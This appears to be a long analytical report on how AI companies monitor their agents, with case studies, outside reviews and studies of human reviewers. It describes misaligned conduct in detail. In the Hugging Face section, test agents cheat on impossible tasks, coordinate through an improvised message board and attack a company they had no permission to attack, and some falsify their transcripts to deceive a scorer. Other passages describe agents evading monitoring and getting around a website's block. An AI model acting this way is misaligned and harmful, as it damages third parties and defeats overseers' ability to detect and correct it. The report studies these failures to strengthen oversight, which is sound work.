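| Automated investigation | The transcript alongside network logs and other records | Cases from sensitive work, before the system decides whether to alert a person |

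OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, which also causes more false alarms. The reviewer receives the same context the agent had when it acted, so in the earlier example of the deleted database table, it would see the live customer orders that auto mode's monitor never receives. One investigator looks for security problems that need intervention, such as an agent leaving its closed environment, and another looks for behaviour that alignment researchers should study.

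The later monitoring layers add some high-level understanding. An investigator that knows the purpose of an evaluation can better judge whether the agent had permission for what it did. Network logs can show that an agent reached an outside server even if the agent doesn't report it.

However, the system takes this wider view only after a narrower check has flagged something. The two agents that each deleted the backup the other was relying on had both checked before deleting, so a reviewer reading either conversation would probably pass it, and no investigator would open the case. Hierarchical summarisation runs without a flag, so it has a better chance of finding such a case if its summaries keep the archive names. A company therefore needs both methods.

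### Which model does the reading

In March, OpenAI's monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the company called its most powerful model. Anthropic's delayed monitoring uses models weaker than the ones they monitor. Google DeepMind describes its monitors as trusted AI systems that supervise agents it treats as potentially misaligned.

A monitor built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes, and it would be a poor choice for a company worried that the model has hidden aims. A weaker, older model reduces the risk from hidden aims but is worse at interpreting the agent's activity.

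All three companies depend heavily on reading the chain of thought, which is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning, compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Shah and Flynn expect that companies will have to analyse behaviour, and perhaps inspect models' inner workings, as models learn to hide their reasoning or to reason without visible text. Google DeepMind's plan sets four levels of detection measures according to how well a model could evade monitoring. OpenAI's probes already inspect internal activity, though the company is still testing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

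Readable reasoning can also mislead a monitor. METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced AI models, examined an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. Diario TI reports that a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. The model's reasons probably made its actions seem acceptable. In the controlled tests described earlier, however, monitors usually did better when they could read the reasoning.

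This is a clear case of an understanding gap, because the monitor had more information but detected less. It is only one incident, though, and a 1% flag rate per action doesn't mean the monitor missed it altogether. If an agent took 100 actions and the flags were independent, the chance of at least one flag would be 63%. But a reviewer could easily dismiss one flag in a hundred actions as a false alarm, while fifty flags would be much harder to dismiss. Running a monitor both with and without the reasoning would help catch such cases, though it would also add false alarms.

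A model that loses reward during training whenever a monitor flags it may learn to avoid being flagged without changing its behaviour. Anthropic uses a separate monitor to search training data for cheating, and says it does not train its models against that monitor. It also modified the design of a new classifier for its riskier training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

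### How soon a person hears

OpenAI's March system sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system monitored tens of millions of coding runs over five months and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by OpenAI staff deliberately testing it. People could read all of these, since they averaged about seven a day. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

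OpenAI now has the reviewer check internal Codex use and the training of its most advanced models at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. Because a turn can be long, the company is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed off from it. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

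Human responses are slower elsewhere at OpenAI. Diario TI reports that, outside the training of the most advanced models, alerts reach human responders only during working hours. An alert at 6 p.m. on Friday could therefore wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. Diario TI also reports that alerts are switched off for internal Codex traffic, so people may not respond promptly even if the monitors check every Codex transcript and detect a problem in one. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms are one of the limits on alerting.

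OpenAI reported another response gap in October. That month, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* described a case in which a monitor kept recording its findings while alerts to people were off. OpenAI did not give the case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately. The company has since instructed the model that reviews Codex's actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require an argument that monitoring is adequate for each category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short.

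A company can also send the warning to the person who set the task. In July, OpenAI described a monitor that checks an agent's whole run, as it develops, for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit the user set. It can pause the session for the user to review. The user usually knows what the work is for, which a security team may not, and can let the agent continue if the warning was false. This doesn't help if the user isn't there to respond or is the one misusing the agent.

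Anthropic's main system for monitoring internal use reviews transcripts afterward. METR found that human review ran days behind, according to Diario TI. In August, only about 50 cases a week reached a person at Anthropic, so that volume would not explain the delay unless each case took a long time to understand.

Shah and Flynn propose that the speed of response should depend on the harm an agent could do. Low-risk, reversible actions can be reviewed later, but a monitor has to block the most dangerous actions before they happen. The million coding tasks helped Google DeepMind build a live monitor for its agent Gemini Spark, so the company can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion. Most of the events its prototype flagged came from agents misreading a request or being too eager to complete it, not from hostile intent. Accidental deletion does as much damage as deliberate deletion,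 so a monitor that checked only for bad intentions would miss much of what users care about.

### What outside reviewers found

In February 2026, METR began assessing whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust.

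METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation. This is reassuring about what companies can do once they suspect something, but less so about small deployments or the period before anyone has a reason to investigate.

METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the company's monitoring, and METR and Redwood Research later tested OpenAI's system. In both reviews, the testers found weaknesses that could leave activity unmonitored or cause a monitor to judge it acceptable.

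METR's researcher at Anthropic needed only modest effort to evade the monitors, but he could plan in private, while an AI agent doing the same work would have had to reason in text that the monitors read. METR judged that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read his notes, and that current models would find it very hard to do what he did. This conclusion depends on models having to write down their plans, and METR reached it before OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, so it may not hold for newer models.

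The review of OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August and covered an earlier version of its monitoring system than the one OpenAI described in October. According to Diario TI, METR and Redwood found that around 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July may not have been. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found. The 99.9% coverage it reported in March was for an earlier period, so both figures may be right. If so, the unmonitored share grew about a hundredfold in a few months, from 0.1% to around 10%.

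In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. It agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It also pointed to areas of reduced coverage. Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). If limited capability keeps the risk low, the same monitoring will give less protection as models improve.

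The reviewers depended on the companies in several ways. Participants in the Frontier Risk Report could redact non-public details, and they could withdraw at any point before approving the release of their information, without METR disclosing that they had withdrawn. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor especially relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. Diario TI did not find a published review of Google DeepMind's system like METR's reviews at the other two companies.

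Anthropic (2026) corrected an April risk assessment to clarify that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of a monitoring system.

### Misses that nobody has counted

The share of problems that a company deals with in time is the product of three rates:

share dealt with in time = c × d × r

A company's monitoring can have high coverage and still miss nearly half of problems. Suppose monitors read the traffic containing 99% of problems (coverage) and recognise 70% of those (the detection rate). If 80% of the recognised problems reach someone able to act in time, the company deals with about 55% of all problems in time. Raising coverage to 100% would lift this only to 56%, while raising the detection rate to 90% would lift it to 71%.

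The detection rate is the hardest of the three to know. OpenAI said that its March monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others. This is useful evidence. If employees had reported 30 cases, for example, the monitor's miss rate on such cases would probably be below 10%. But employees report only what they notice, and behaviour that people notice is probably also easier for a monitor to detect. Cases that both employees and the monitor missed don't appear in the comparison.

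The random 5% that OpenAI sends past its probes gives a better estimate of how many problems the probes miss. If the reviewer finds three real problems in that sample, the probes have probably missed about 60 in total. Finding none is harder to interpret, because even if the probes had missed 58 problems, the sample would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. The estimate also leaves out any kind of problem that neither the probes nor the reviewer recognises.

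Staff could read a random sample of the transcripts the reviewer passed, but serious problems are too rare for this to measure them well. If staff read 1,000 transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% contain a problem they would recognise. At a company with 10 million runs a day, that still allows up to 30,000 such runs a day, far more than the 100 that mattered in the earlier illustration.

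Companies test monitors on staged or recorded events. OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face attack with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their closed environment, which was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. The replay suggests that better coverage would have given people time to act, if someone had been on duty to receive the alert. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the monitors, and it has published no independent check of the result. The replay is therefore weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of attack in time.

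Staged tests may also overstate how well monitors work if the model can tell it is being tested. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise evaluations and understand its monitoring better than researchers believe. If so, researchers have less reason to be confident that models cannot exploit gaps in the monitoring.

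Some misses are discovered only by chance or much later. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not notice that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on some of its traffic. The Next Web reported the lapse in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The classifiers could not detect anything in those chats, however well they performed in tests.

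Searches of old records can also miss incidents. After the breaches during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had an AI agent help find the evaluation transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, scanned about 141,000 of them, and identified three incidents. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

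## Incidents that were recognised late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the agents' behaviour three times since late May. But the company did not realise that its own agents were behind the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

Two investigations published on 26 August help show who knew what and when. OpenAI described its own findings in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and summarised them in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

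### Three sightings before the breach

OpenAI intended most of these agents to work alone and without internet access. Many needed to install software, so the company let them download it from an internal package server. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note on this server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet.

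| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package server | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and identified the message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
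| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the break-in, rebuilt the server and blocked the known weakness. Testing resumed |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no detection in these days |
| 16–17 July | Were attacking OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
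| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert started the investigation that linked the agents to Hugging Face |

The on-call staff who responded on 27 June came closest to understanding what was happening. They knew that agents in a test were leaving each other messages and using the server to get further into the network. Eight days later, according to the technical report, the leaders handling the outage did not know that the message board existed or why communication between the agents mattered. The on-call staff's findings had not reached the people deciding whether testing could resume.

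Those leaders treated the outage as a security problem. They removed the exposed credentials, blocked the weakness and had the server rebuilt, which unintentionally erased the message board too. This would have been a good response to an outside attacker, but the agents were still there, and some had learned to look for such openings. The model behind the later attack had been in training while the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for communicating through improvised channels. Agents started a new message board on the rebuilt server within three days of it coming online.

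In the earlier example of the overloaded server, a simple counter was enough to reveal the problem. At OpenAI, the overload was obvious, but people repaired the server without understanding why so many agents were using it.

The alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials after the break-in, and had come across OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking the victim to cancel the credentials.

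### What the agents wrote down

METR and Redwood found that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. All or nearly all had been assigned tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified weakness.

Many of these tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat, and found each other while doing so. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they spent days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI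 had not switched on. METR concluded that the attack grew out of this effort, mainly because the agents hoped to find information about the scorer.

The agents were open about what they were doing. One wrote in its chain of thought when it found the message board, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Another noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face. A third acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but gave its reasons for going ahead: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

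METR's evidence shows that a person who read one of these transcripts would often have seen an agent admit that it was attacking a company it had no permission to attack. This contradicts Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University quoted in The Indian Express, who said that none of the agents looked suspicious individually and that the danger emerged only at the level of the group. Arora is right, though, that one transcript could not reveal the size of the attack. A company might record a single cheating agent and carry on, but 700 agents attacking another company are a reason to stop the whole test.

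Arora also said that about one in five agents had tried to alter their activity records to hide what they had done. METR found that at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, but only about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small and obvious experiments. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler changes.

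None of the agents told a person. METR had a model search every transcript for agents that considered alerting someone, and it found between three and six. One wrote that there was no user to notify, and another that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Some raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board instead. Many agents therefore recognised that the attack was wrong, but either did not know whom to alert, which is the fifth part of high-level understanding, or had no way of reaching that person.

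### An investigation too large to read

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If every transcript were that long, reading them all would take about 65 years of full-time work. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits.

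They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, using an estimated $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on analysing messages. At that price, investigating the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring flags each week would cost $30 million a week. Ordinary transcripts are presumably much shorter and would cost less to investigate, but a company still could not afford to examine every flagged one so thoroughly.

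The AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

A third analyst's write-up didn't make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, and had described the change as a harmless diagnostic. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the write-up might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the agent had approval from other agents on the message board. METR found no evidence that either analyst had lied, but it did find that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

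GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the same flaw could have affected both the attack and the investigation. If the model tends to accept another agent's approval as permission, it may do so both when it acts and when it judges other agents' actions. METR's second opinion came from another AI analyst in the same investigation, which is weak protection against a shared mistake. An analyst built on another developer's model might have been a better check.

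The main counts are more reliable than the AI-written descriptions. To check whether important agents were missing from their data, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. The count of 700 attackers depends on AI classification, so it is less certain than the number of messages.

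### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators did not study the first messages in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the late May sighting, the advice on 27 June and what the leaders knew on 5 July.

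Shortly before the investigation began, METR had proposed a much broader kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for the origins of the behaviour. In August, the investigators read transcripts with the full chain of thought and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had locked it away, and the investigation's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

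OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where noted. It took no payment apart from the credits, but acknowledges considering whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Some readers objected that an investigation is not independent if the company can edit the report and refuse access next time. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back to examine more data. Both points are fair, and the restrictions matter more for some findings than for others. OpenAI had little reason to inflate the number of agents in the attack, but it had an interest in how people judged its early response.

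OpenAI's summary says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while its technical report says that they "could have". Neither document names the team that saw the activity in May or says whom that team told.

### Warnings without a monitor

OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on the tests involved in the Hugging Face incident, so the main failure during the attack was a coverage gap. The incident therefore provides little evidence of what a monitor reading one transcript would have missed.

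The earlier failures involved people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them, which are different problems. On 27 June, responders identified the message board but let the test continue, which was at least a failure to act. It was also a failure to understand if they thought the agents were merely misusing a server and didn't see that the agents had learned to work together. On 5 July, the leaders didn't know something that other people in the company already knew.

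OpenAI argues that better coverage would have made a large difference. In August, it claimed that the monitors it had by then would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. This claim has the same weakness as the replay described earlier. OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitors better at detecting these kinds of behaviour, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitors of early July would have done.

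A test of auto-review is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI already offered this tool to customers. In auto-review, a second model checks an agent's riskier commands before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI applied it to some of the agents' recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The company doesn't say how many runs it tested or how often auto-review flags harmless commands in similar tests.

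Even randomly checking a small share of the transcripts might have been enough to catch the attack. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up 4% of them. Anthropic samples some of its traffic at a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, OpenAI would have read 60 transcripts, with about a 90% chance of including at least one from an agent on the message board.

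But an earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the test continued. OpenAI says its new monitors would have given only about a day's warning. The company has since introduced rules on when responders must pause a test, without which people might have set aside the new monitors' alert too.

### Whether one transcript will be enough

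Commenters on METR's report mostly agreed that monitors could have caught the event in July by reading transcripts individually, when agents were announcing the message board in capital letters. They disagreed about whether this method would catch a similar event in future, as agents become more common and perhaps less candid.

One commenter described a hypothetical employee who handles alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents and reads summaries of their transcripts. The models that write these summaries may describe the agents' behaviour too charitably, as METR's analyst did. Many of the alerts would be false. Agents often look up unrelated material during long tasks, so an alert about an agent trying to open a Hugging Face account might not seem worth investigating. The commenter expected that a similar attack could go undetected if there were ten times as many agents and they wrote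 a little less openly.

Another commenter replied that this alert would be far too mild, and that a competent monitor should report that the agent was cheating, coordinating with other agents through an unintended channel, and trying to break into another company. A knowledgeable person would recognise this as serious after reading almost any one of the transcripts. On this view, a company mainly needs to monitor more transcripts and tell its monitors to compare what the agent did with what the user wanted.

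The first commenter answered that attempted hacking may become so common in tests that people stop reading alerts about it. As companies have more agents work in teams, messages between agents will also look less unusual. If agents divide a harmful plan among themselves, each transcript may contain only a small part of it. A third commenter added that agents can benefit from one another's work without mentioning it in their reasoning, and suggested looking for coordination in the records of the systems the agents use.

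The evidence from July supports the second commenter's position for agents like these. Their transcripts contained plain admissions, and METR found that the agents seldom tried to hide from people. But this depends on agents continuing to write down their intentions, and OpenAI's findings about Astra's reasoning show that companies can't assume they will. The false-alarm argument also applies now. In a hacking test, every agent tries to break into something, so a monitor that flags hacking will flag them all. To pick out the attack on Hugging Face, the monitor needs information on which target each agent had permission to attack.

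Researchers could test part of this disagreement on the July transcripts. They could remove the most explicit statements, then give one group of monitors single transcripts and another group sets of related transcripts. If the first group still did nearly as well as the second, the second commenter's position would be much stronger.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

A case report can show that something is possible. The events of July showed that agents in separate tests can find one another, and that a company can fail to recognise an attack by its own agents. A report can also show how a failure happened, for example that on-call staff knew something their leaders did not. It can't show how often such failures occur, because investigators choose a case after learning how it ended.

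The advice on 27 June looks poor now, but judging it fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. OpenAI has not published that number. Suppose that 199 out of 200 such alerts lead to nothing. Responders who let every test continue would be right 99.5% of the time, and that record could still reflect a bad policy. Pausing is worthwhile if

chance of a breach > cost of a pause / cost of a breach

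If a pause costs $50,000 and a breach costs $20 million, for example, pausing is worthwhile when more than one alert in 400 (0.25%) is a real breach. If one in 200 is real, responders should pause for every alert, even though they would almost always find nothing.

Counting known incidents doesn't solve the problem of missing comparisons either. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but these are only the incidents that companies noticed and shared. OpenAI began investigating July's events because agents attacked its own systems and set off an alarm. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken longer to find them.

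Early accounts can also be wrong. In July, The Decoder reported that at least a week had passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that it was responsible. OpenAI's August account put the first sighting in late May, about eight weeks before the discovery. The Decoder also reported that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions, but METR later concluded that most were mainly interested in the scorer. This matters because a monitor told to look for stolen answers might not recognise a search for scoring software.

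The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, is stronger than OpenAI's statement that the signals could have led to an earlier response. One earlier response, rebuilding the server in July, did not prevent the breach.

### Real companies inside a test

Anthropic misconfigured cybersecurity tests in a way that let Claude reach the internet, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. An agent in a cybersecurity test is told to attack a computer, so the transcript of a successful attack on a real company may look like that of a successful test.

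If a bank hired a locksmith to test its security and the locksmith received the wrong address, a video of the work would show somebody skilfully doing the agreed job. A viewer would need to know the right address to see the mistake.

A reader of Claude's transcripts similarly had to work out whether a target was real or simulated. Real systems may contain clues, such as customer names or recent messages, but test designers include realistic details too. The agent's reasoning may not help, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation will describe a real target as part of the exercise. The most reliable evidence was in the network settings and the list of approved targets.

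In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, many agents wrote that their target was out of bounds, so a monitor could have relied on those statements. For Anthropic's tests, a simple program that checked every address an agent contacted against the list of approved targets might have been more useful than a highly capable model reading the transcript. The program would have needed a correct list, and a company that misconfigured a test may also have made a mistake in the list.

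### The Medicare portal

In the last case, an OpenAI agent had the ordinary task of gathering and summarising publicly available data on medical spending. The Indian Express reports that when the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked one route, the agent tried another and got in. OpenAI's disclosures about access to Australian and US government websites began on 23 September.

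Arora argues that monitoring should have treated a second attempt after a refusal as a warning sign. A monitor could apply this rule to a single transcript without knowing anything about Medicare, but agents often retry after refusals, and often should. A page may be temporarily unavailable, or a user may want the agent to look for a permitted alternative, as Claude Code's agent does after auto mode blocks a command. If one harmless run in 20 included such a retry, a company with 10 million runs a day would get about 500,000 false alarms daily.

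A useful monitor would have to distinguish a fault from a deliberate restriction, which requires knowing why the website refused access and whether the second route was open to the public. The task is little help, because "publicly available data" describes what the user wanted, not which parts of the site the agent was allowed to enter. Arora makes the broader point that monitors can only check agents against limits that somebody has defined, and many organisations deploy agents without defining those limits clearly.

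It is also hard to say which gap delayed recognition. If OpenAI learned of the access weeks before telling the website's operator, the delay was a response gap. If the company discovered it only while searching old records, either no monitor had been watching or a monitor had passed the run as routine. The date of a public disclosure doesn't show which of these happened. An incident report would need to give the dates when the access happened, when someone at the company understood it, and when the operator was told.

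OpenAI has been searching 50 petabytes of data for other such cases, at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has told over 100 organisations about potential unauthorised activity. Some of this activity may turn out to be harmless. In the other cases, OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, but the affected organisations learned of it only after the company searched those records.

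## Human reviewers and large numbers of alarms

Monitoring also depends on how people respond to what it finds, as OpenAI's alert of 27 June showed. Two studies from 2026 examine how people check the work of AI agents. Hospitals, refineries and stock markets have dealt with narrow automatic signals for much longer, and some of their remedies are directly relevant to AI monitoring.

### Faults hidden behind a passing check

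Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each write six short Python programs with the help of an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a fault that an automatic check detected, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the check missed. Participants' code had to pass the check before they could hand it in, but they were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

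A passing check in this experiment is like an all-clear from a narrow monitor. Participants readily noticed the faults that made the check fail, but they fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults with a usable result.

| Task | Hidden fault | Share fixed | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 8% | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 25% | 4.08 |
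| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 33% | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 50% | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 75% | 4.50 |

Each row covers only 11 or 12 attempts, so small differences between tasks mean little. But the difference between one success in 12 and nine in 12 is large, and participants' confidence hardly changed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5.

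In 65 of the 71 tasks, the reviewers did more than the compulsory check. In 23 of those, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In another 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the fault. They misread that evidence five times, and four times they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. Most of the missed faults therefore survived because nobody had produced evidence of them.

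In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. It still gave the right answer on the supplied example and on a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should be zero.

Confidence probably stayed flat because everyone saw finished code, a passing check and plausible output, whichever task they were doing. To find the fault, they had to think of the one case that would reveal it, and people can't easily notice that they have failed to think of something. One participant said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

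Some signs of effort distinguished successes from failures better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though part of the difference may be the time it took to make the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, presumably reading or thinking, so a company that judged its reviewers by clicks and keystrokes could reward the wrong ones. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate successes from failures. But the 16 participants who fixed one hidden fault and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed.

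Halfway through, participants saw how their first three programs had done. The share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but targeted them better. Their confidence barely changed. Dissanayake and colleagues caution that participants may also have been learning the tasks.

A visible failure may sharpen attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak. If the effect is real, it is worrying for reviewers of AI alarms, who see many harmless cases between real problems.

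Participants in the experiment had more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer who finds one real problem in thousands of cases, because a third of their tasks contained a hidden fault. But nothing depended on the programs, and one participant admitted putting in less effort for that reason. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

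### How professional developers review agents

Experienced people with real work at stake may check differently. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at work, most of them daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, so the group does not represent developers in general.

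The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. They seldom watched it work. Small jobs finished quickly, and developers who noticed trouble often did so only because a run was taking unusually long. Correcting an agent mid-run was unreliable, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

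The developers did most of their checking after the work was finished. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter. Several took longer to understand an agent's code than their own. Each correction also required another full review, because the agent might have changed other parts of the program while making it.

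Faced with this amount of reading, the developers took four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, function names and diagrams for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

The second shortcut let hidden faults through in the experiment with Python programs, but it can still be sound. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people wrote tests covering everything the product had to do. Knowing that the tests cover everything, however, requires the same understanding as a careful review.

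Trusting agents with unfamiliar work is harder to justify, because people then check less where they are most likely to miss a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked right. Another gave two agents the same request and felt safer when they agreed, but the tests of correlated errors showed that agreement between two good models is weaker evidence than it appears.

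Splitting the work into small pieces makes each piece easier to check, but it can also hide conflicts between them. One developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different decision hours later in another. Someone who reviewed the two parts separately could reasonably approve both and end up with a program whose parts didn't fit together.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair for the small jobs these developers delegated. But interviews can't show how many faults the developers missed. The developers also described agents from mid-2025, and longer unattended runs leave more to review at the end.

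### When people stop checking

Psychologists studied similar behaviour in pilots and plant operators long before AI agents existed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related failures. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is relying on a system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for other evidence.

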